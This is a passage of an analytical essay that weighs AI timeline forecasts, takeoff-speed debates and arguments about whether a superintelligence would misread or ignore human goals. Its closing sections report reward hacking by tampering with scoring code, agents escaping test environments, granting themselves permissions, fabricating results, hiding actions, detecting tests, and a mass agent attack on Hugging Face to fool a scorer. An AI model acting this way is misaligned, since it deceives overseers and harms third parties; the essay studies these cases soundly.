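| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
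| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | None, but Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | Lifland's work on the gap between benchmarks and real jobs; smaller gains from larger training runs |
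| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 or 2028 for full coding automation |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed developers down |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo largely agreed with Greenblatt's analysis |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | No separate reason |
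| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding; shorter doubling times |

Some of these reasons are new measurements, and others are changes in the forecasters' reasoning. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this is largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland's shift in mid-2024 is the weakest evidence, because he remembers it as at least partly due to the people he was spending time with.

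When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 50% over later years. The most likely year is then 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. Several newspapers reported the later dates the authors gave in 2025 as a retreat from a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates later, but by less than the headlines implied. The authors are partly to blame for the confusion. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving the story to a later year would have been a lot of work.

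In August 2026 the group added two more ways to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, one of them based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the current speedup is 1.2x, at the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

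The third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The largest recent change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had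 been about 2030. The group's estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Only three months earlier, the estimated speed-up of AI research had been well behind the scenario, and further behind than most other quantities. Progress may have jumped since then, but at least part of the earlier estimate was probably wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who revised their forecasts should have done so sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this acceleration. He still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam's figures point the opposite way from METR's, but both could be accurate, since Naam's come from OpenAI and Google while METR's come from Anthropic.

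Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave them untested.

### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

*AI 2027* cites previous forecasting successes as part of the basis for its scenario. Kokotajlo's best-known one is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He was broadly right that companies would turn large language models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, train them on images as well as text, and spend far more on them amid great public excitement. He was also broadly right that AI assistants would be in wide use by 2026. But he did not expect AI to play the board game Diplomacy at expert level until 2025, and Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022.

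His forecast about propaganda was wrong. In the story, governments and political movements use AI to persuade and censor so effectively that by 2026 the internet has split into separate ideological territories. People use AI to make propaganda, but it has not divided the internet this way.

The story gave few probabilities, so nobody can score it as strictly as a tournament forecast. Still, its main error resembles those in *AI 2027*, which overestimated how strongly China and the public would react. In both scenarios, Kokotajlo predicted AI capabilities better than he predicted people's responses to them.

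### Whether early accuracy supports the later steps

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario fiction and its logic thin. He accepts that it could happen but thinks it far more likely that it won't. In November 2025 he took Kokotajlo's later dates as agreement that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030 at the time, so Marcus overstated their agreement, and his reading no longer describes Kokotajlo's view.

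Marcus's doubt about the logic is harder to answer. As in the XPT, early results can't show which forecasters are more accurate when their predictions for those results were similar. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted 88% by the end of that year. Both predictions were too high, and neither result shows what a superintelligence would want. Forecasters also disagree about how much such scores reveal about how close human-level AI is. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company with later timelines.

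Lifland replies that a vague story is more likely to be true but less useful. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were improbable. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their AI develops. Leaving out everything improbable would also have made the story too calm. An upheaval with a 3% chance each month is unlikely in any given month but has about a 52% chance of happening within two years.

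This is a good answer to critics who dismiss the scenario because its details are unlikely, but it doesn't make the early grades evidence for the later steps. Stretching the dates assumes that the same events will happen in the same order, only later. A slow start in valuations or benchmark scores can't show whether AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. The grading also doesn't include a multiplier for misalignment or for how a committee would vote.

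The scenario's takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, which researchers can at least measure. METR's November estimate of that speedup therefore bears on the disputed part of the forecast much more directly than OpenAI's revenue does. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

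## Whether one AI project would suddenly outrun the rest

In *AI 2027*, one company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky had forecast a much more abrupt change, which he called "foom". He expected that a single AI would at some point improve itself, over weeks or even hours, until it was far more capable than anything else in the world.

His forecast depends on four premises:

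1. An AI can improve its own design.
2. The gains compound within weeks or less, because each improvement helps the AI find the next one.
3. A small project can do this, because it needs insight more than it needs equipment.
4. The project that gets there first ends up so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

The premises can fail separately. For example, AI could improve itself very quickly without giving anyone a lasting lead if several companies developed self-improving AI at about the same time.

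### Bostrom on speed and advantage

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave these ideas their best-known form. It classifies takeoffs by how long they last and gives their speed as what Bostrom called optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise sharply after a crossover point, beyond which the system does most of the work to improve itself.

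If the system does all of this work, the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes three, and intelligence becomes infinite after a year. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, growth is only linear. The equation therefore can't show that takeoff will be fast unless we know how recalcitrance will change, and in 2014 nobody had measured recalcitrance for systems near human level.

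Bostrom also defined a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether a project gains this advantage depends on how its lead over rivals compares with the length of the takeoff. A rival six months behind has no chance to respond to a takeoff that lasts a week, but can stay fairly close throughout one that lasts ten years.

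### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve each other, and to keep the best improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

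The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help his team build better computer tools, which would then help it build still better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and an early form of the web. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

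Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor pull away from the others, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when one win makes the next easier. In his account, the gap shrinks when competitors can learn about each other's work, share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

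Yudkowsky's reply is somewhat persuasive, because at Engelbart's laboratory the same people did the thinking with better tools, whereas an AI that improved itself would change the system that does the thinking. Still, the example shows that an early start on a very general technology, even with the right vision of where it will lead, can give surprisingly little advantage.

### Scoring the debate

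In 2023 a blogger went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate and its later additions, looking for predictions that could be compared with what had happened since. For each one, the blogger asked which debater's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Situation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Language models had far surpassed it |
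| Which will come first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | AI was far ahead |
| Can AI systems easily share knowledge and improvements? | No | Yes, once designs become more standard | Most developers used similar designs and reused each other's methods |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms, by far | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Training runs had grown enormously |

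The blogger gave Hanson a slight edge overall, but accepted that someone who weighted Cyc heavily enough could call it a draw. Counting questions seems a poor way to decide, because the table's last two rows are much more relevant to whether one small project could pull ahead.

Yudkowsky badly underestimated the computing power AI would need. He roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But Hanson also went too far when he wrote in 2011 that new designs deserved only small credit for recent successes. In the Epoch AI estimates used to correct Cotra's forecast, the computation used in training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of three, so algorithms account for a little under half of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

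The question about sharing is harder to score. Several readers of the 2023 comparison would have scored it for Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new models from scratch, and two separately trained language models can't directly exchange what they know. Developers can usefully average the internal numbers of two models, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained model. Methods spread far more easily than learned knowledge. An improvement to the transformer, the design behind most language models, can also help with speech and images. This favours Hanson on whether one project will outrun the rest, since rivals who can copy a method can catch up by training their own models.

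### Whether general models vindicate Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thinks events have supported him. In 2021 he said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the scale between him and Hanson. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, whereas GPT-3 had a simple design and was more general than even he, Yudkowsky, had argued AI would be.

The blogger who compared their predictions searched the debate for this argument and couldn't find it in the form Yudkowsky remembered. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do biology research as well as people could also learn many other jobs. That is a claim about how general a capable system will be, and a general system need not have a simple design. He had also said that perhaps ten important insights, or even one or two, separated existing AI from human level, while Hanson expected a great many small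 ones. The transformer seems to support Yudkowsky's view, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the product of hundreds of small improvements.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much an AI would need to learn from existing human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a good design could do without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could advance quickly in this way. Language models later became the most general AI systems by training on a large fraction of everything people had written.

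Yudkowsky was closer to right about how general a single system could be, and Hanson about what it would need to learn from. But it is hard to credit Hanson with expecting anything like GPT-3, because he praised Cyc, whose knowledge people typed in one fact at a time. Language models learned from ordinary text instead.

### Christiano's gradualism

By 2018 the main argument for a gradual takeoff came from Paul Christiano. He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still have a very large effect. The world should therefore change a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence. His test for this is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern of worse versions coming first.

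"Slow" is a misleading name for this view, because the view implies that AI will transform the world sooner. The view also changes what people should prepare for. If takeoff is sudden, researchers have to solve alignment in advance, without practising on systems nearly as capable. In Christiano's version they get that practice, but they have to work while governments and companies are reacting to a rapidly changing economy.

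### Why many researchers changed their minds

The researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled in 2020 that a few years earlier, effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had mostly expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. Some had wondered whether someone starting a machine learning PhD would finish too late to help. He thought that over about three years the average view had moved towards gradual progress and later dates, and that people had begun to worry about a wider range of dangers from AI.

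Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could fully explain the shift in views. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. Machine learning had already largely replaced older, hand-programmed approaches by the time Bostrom's book came out. He suspected that people had deferred to each other too much, examined the original arguments too little, and not realised how uncertain some of the community's leading figures were. He also pointed out that if the new consensus was wrong, people had made a more recent mistake by adopting it.

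Another researcher who had been there remembered it differently. In his experience, few people had changed their minds, and the average view had shifted because younger people who agreed with Christiano had arrived. He suggested that their training in machine learning had shaped their views. Rohin Shah, one of the newcomers he named, replied that neither he nor the others named had such a background. Shah said they had chosen machine learning because they already disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute about what would work.

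These are recollections, and no survey tracked the group's views on takeoff over those years. But if the arguments were old and many people in the group had joined recently, the shift towards gradualism is weak evidence that gradualism is true.

### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in late 2021, and Scott Alexander summarises the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Their views partly overlapped, since Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

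Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or design technology, so small changes may have been enough to produce large gains in those abilities. AI companies are looking for that kind of gain and will probably take each one as soon as they can. Yudkowsky accepted that this should change the shape of the curve of AI progress somewhat, but didn't think it showed that the curve would be smooth.

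He also gave reasons why smooth progress might barely show in economic output until it was too late. Governments could delay useful products such as self-driving cars until after a catastrophe, or an AI that wanted power could hide its abilities until it was ready.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if its multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001.

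AI progress could become self-sustaining, like the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, without necessarily becoming sudden. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. At 0.999 it produces 1,000, and at 1.001 the process never stops. But at 1.001 the number of improvements per round takes about 690 rounds to double. A round lasts a tiny fraction of a second in a reactor, but if a round of AI research took a week, the doubling would take 13 years. For a takeoff within weeks, *k* would have to rise well above 1 or the rounds would have to become extremely short.

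Alexander found Christiano's argument stronger. He thought Yudkowsky had to assume a long period in which better AI barely helps with research, followed by AI that can do all of it. Alexander doubted this because interns in some laboratories already do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that output would double over four years before it doubled over one year at 69%, about four points lower than before the exchange.

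### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because their predictions for the next few years were similar. Both expected steady growth at first, but Yudkowsky thought it would end with everyone dying suddenly. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

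In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's language model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without tools or internet access, in two sessions of four and a half hours each, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

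Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so the result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Neither of them had expected a gold. Christiano's 8% was also close to the 8.6% that experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the same achievement in 2022, so his mistake was a common one.

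Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Companies had spent little on proving theorems, so even a sudden jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth where competition is intense. The result is much better evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than about how sudden takeoff will be. It is also slight evidence against one project pulling far ahead, because two companies reached the same score at the same contest.

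### The return of fast takeoff

Fast takeoff returned as a forecast of continuous progress over a few years. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, as Alexander recounts in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander had previously called this kind of forecast "slow", but he now compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and still terrifying. A takeoff lasting a few years is moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

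Christiano's view moved in a similar direction. A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently his, gives a 40% to 50% chance that output will double in one year before it doubles over four years, up from 30%. It puts the chance of a truly sudden jump below 10%. Most of the probability he now gave to a fast takeoff was for cases close to the boundary with a slow one.

In a simple model from the reply, that line falls where AI output roughly triples each year. The model assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output, set at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total goes from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, which took the total from about 1 to 2. With a little human growth added, that is a doubling over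 four years, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output grows much faster than that, the takeoff counts as fast. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025. If AI output grew at that rate in the model, total output would rise by only about a third over the four years before the first one-year doubling.

Revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, and such growth rarely lasts. According to the reply, takeoff may also be slower because people and AI often produce more together than separately. But the calculation shows that AI's contribution could grow smoothly every year and still fail Christiano's test. Growth would also fail the test if AI fully automated research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, and the economy then doubled within a year. World output would not have had time to double over four years first.

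Gradualists expected AI to earn substantial revenue before any takeoff, and that part of their forecast has already done well. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff might have expected AI to earn very little beforehand. A defender of gradualism suggested imagining a person who thought annual revenue before takeoff could end up anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue had reached about $30 billion by the end of 2025, which ruled out outcomes this person had given a 58% chance. This person should therefore lose credibility by a factor of about 2.4 relative to someone who had been sure revenue would get at least this far. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that they always expected the break to come when AI could do AI research on its own, and that ordinary sales before then are weak evidence about it.

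### The four premises in late 2026

The premise about small projects has been wrong so far. In 2006 the Singularity Institute, a small organisation Yudkowsky helped found, was raising money to build a self-improving AI itself. Twenty years later, the leading systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. A new insight could still make that spending unnecessary, but none has yet brought a small group close to the front.

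AI now helps to improve AI, though people still direct the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figures come from Anthropic's own index, and its own models made the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure AI's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly to make it ten times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger than 1.35 times, because AI also helps people with the parts they lead.

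Gains that compound within weeks have not appeared. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, and Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 was four months, so the pace had risen by roughly a tenth. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. That would be a much bigger change, but the estimate covers only one company, and the faster pace would have to last longer to count as a sustained doubling. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining, roughly equivalent to a multiplication factor below 1. This evidence does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected the explosion only after AI could improve itself without much human help, but it does count against the view that AI would be useless for research until just before that point.

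Nobody has tested whether the first project to automate its research would gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals in 2025. That is about 4% of the four-year takeoff in Davidson's forecast, and rivals who can hire the same people and copy the same methods could probably remain competitive over that time. If takeoff lasted a week, a two-month lead would be more than enough for a decisive advantage. The lead could also grow if companies kept their best models for their own research, and outsiders would then have trouble measuring it.

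## Whether a superintelligence would misread or ignore human goals

How much it matters that one AI project gets ahead depends partly on what its system would do with the lead. Forecasters have given two reasons to expect that the system would not do what people want. One is that it would misread its instructions, and the other is that it would understand what people meant but do something else. Strong evidence against the first may be no evidence against the second, though people often treat the two as a single prediction.

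In a public debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the prediction that a superintelligence would misread human goals. She was responding to an example in which an AI, told to fix climate change, decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her reply that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to understand why they had made the request. This is a good objection to the claim that a machine would misread its instructions, but not to the claim that it would ignore them, since an employee can understand why a company has a rule and still break it.

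### Four ideas in *Superintelligence*

Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Its *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's final goal could, for example, be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is only about whether such a mind is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

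*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose task is to increase a factory's output of paperclips. It improves itself in order to do the job better and, as Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, recounts, starts turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. (Eric Drexler has argued that the pressure towards such aims is much weaker in systems that do bounded tasks.)

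The third idea is that people can't easily specify what they value. In a 2014 interview with the writer Alex, Bostrom considered Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not allow a human being to come to harm. A machine could obey it by preventing anyone from being born, or by sealing every living person in a cocoon and feeding them nutrients. Bostrom thought it hopeless to write rules for everything people care about and how to trade those things off.

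Bostrom called the fourth idea the *treacherous turn*. An AI with bad goals may behave well while it is weak, to avoid being corrected or switched off, and then stop behaving well once people can no longer do either. A system confined to a test computer might cooperate for years to get out, so its good behaviour there would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was out.

### Barnett's argument

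Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had weakened part of this case. He addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

Barnett observed that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what users intend, even when their literal words would allow something else. He argued that anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad and get a readable answer that is nearly as reliable as an average person's. An AI that merely understood human values might not provide such answers, because it could lie or say nothing. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

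A developer could then use those answers as the goal of another system. MIRI had argued that human values are so complicated that it is hard to build an AI that cares about them. If a program can already rate outcomes, the developer only has to make the AI care about those ratings, which are much simpler to specify. Barnett thought this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic, though he agreed that getting an AI to care about anything in particular remained an unsolved problem.

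Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about what an AI prefers, not what it can predict. Another of Barnett's critics pointed out that anyone can phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. One reader objected that a language model is much more useful than a stranger on the phone, because a future AI built from such a model would contain the same understanding and could use it for every decision.

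Soares argued separately that GPT-4's judgement was not in the right form to serve as the goal of a very powerful system. Suppose a program rates outcomes correctly except for one in a million, which it rates far too highly. A person who compares ten options will almost certainly not encounter the error. A machine that searches a billion will find about a thousand overrated outcomes, and it will tend to choose one of them because the error makes that outcome look best. Barnett accepted that a human-level description of values might fail in strange ways under such a powerful search, but he expected millions of well-behaved human-level AIs to help with the problem.

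### What the earlier texts predicted

MIRI's researchers say they never argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Barnett agrees, and he warns at the start of his essay against reading him as saying otherwise. But he argues that they also predicted it would be hard even to write down a usable description of what people want. The best evidence on whether they did is in the essays, papers and talks from before GPT-4. The oldest that Barnett relies on is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from 2007, and most of the others are by Soares and Bensinger.

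| Text | What it argues | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | A device that moves your mother away from the centre of a burning building may throw her out of it, because the wish left out nearly everything you care about | Barnett |
| Bensinger's essay on a genie that "knows, but doesn't care", 2013 | A superintelligence would understand human values but keep the flawed goals its programmers gave it | Both |
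| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | A machine that understands its designers' intentions may not act on them; extracting a person's preferences safely would also be hard | Both |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, is a fairly realistic picture of AI | Barnett |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Working out the intended goals is not enough, because the system must also pursue them; writing the goals out in full is implausible even for simple tasks | Both |

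So both sides are right about different predictions. None of these authors expected a superintelligence to misunderstand what people meant, and the technical agenda cites Bostrom's book for the same point. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He adds that the AI may know perfectly well that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is still the one they coded.

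But several of the texts do treat describing the goal as a serious difficulty in itself. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay on wishes, saying that its point was how much information it takes to describe human values, and that this matters for what an AI must be made to want. The note is a fair account of the essay, and it also supports much of Barnett's claim, because a model that can supply most of that information on request makes it easier at least to describe the values.

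MIRI's researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett guesses that the researchers expected good language understanding to arrive just before human-level AI, too late for anyone to use it in alignment research. If so, that forecast was wrong, because researchers have now had years to work with models that understand ordinary requests.

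Later models have strengthened the evidence for Barnett's observation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* explains that developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn very early what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. The essay also grants that a system can know what such words mean without being motivated by them.

### Cheating and tests

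Cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, help separate the two predictions. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes did this on programming tasks by tampering with the code that measured its performance. METR then asked the model ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, and it answered no every time. These answers make a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but because the model gave them afterwards, they don't show that it considered the user's intention while working.

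By May 2026 METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents had broken out of test environments, given themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, so the problem isn't limited to one company. But the count doesn't show how often agents misbehave, and developers run enormous numbers of them.

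Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's testers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. A model that recognises tests is not necessarily hiding anything, but its good results are weaker evidence that it is trustworthy, as the idea of a treacherous turn implies. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time and an untrustworthy one 50% of the time. A pass then roughly doubles the odds that the model is trustworthy. If the untrustworthy model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds by only about 4%.

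### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, citing an independent investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

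OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, found that the agents already had ways to cheat and apparently broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their false answers.

That motive is hard to fit to either prediction. The agents don't seem to have misunderstood the test, since they would have had no need to fool the scorer if they thought their answers were correct. To that extent, the case supports the view that AI would understand what people wanted and not do it. But it also looks like a failure to specify the goal. OpenAI wanted to know how good the agents were at cybersecurity and measured this with a score, and the agents pursued the score. Language models have made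 it much easier to give instructions in plain English, as Barnett said, but developers still have to grade the results during training and testing, and a capable agent can pursue a high grade instead of what the developers wanted.

Yudkowsky had described something close to this in 2024, in a later exchange with Barnett. He wrote that a program that rates outcomes has to exist somewhere in the physical world, perhaps as a person pressing a button. An AI that experimented to find out what controlled the button, he argued, would discover that drugging the person works too. Barnett answered that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that people could use simpler tools to help them judge while staying in control. The incident is evidence against Barnett's confidence, but not decisive evidence, because the agents were attacking an automated scorer on a test with some impossible problems.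 Human supervisors with more time might be harder to fool.

The agents' behaviour partly matched what instrumental convergence predicts. They organised themselves and gained access to another company's systems without being told to, because both helped with the score. The prediction of self-preservation, the most famous of the convergent aims, held up less well. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents "sacrificing" themselves for the group, including one that hesitated and then ran an experiment that would make it fail its own task. These sacrifices contradict the theory less than they seem to, because on Bostrom's account a system protects itself only as a means to its goal, and if hundreds of other agents share that goal, they can still achieve it without that system.

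Bostrom's treacherous turn fits the evidence worst. In that scenario, an AI hides its intentions until nobody can stop it, but these agents misbehaved while people could still stop them and left a huge written record. In his book, he imagined accidents with automated vehicles becoming rarer as the software improved, until people concluded that smarter AI was safer. In 2026, more capable systems were causing more serious incidents, and people concluded that smarter AI was more dangerous. However, researchers can count only the misbehaviour they detect, so they would miss a system that was hiding its intentions successfully.

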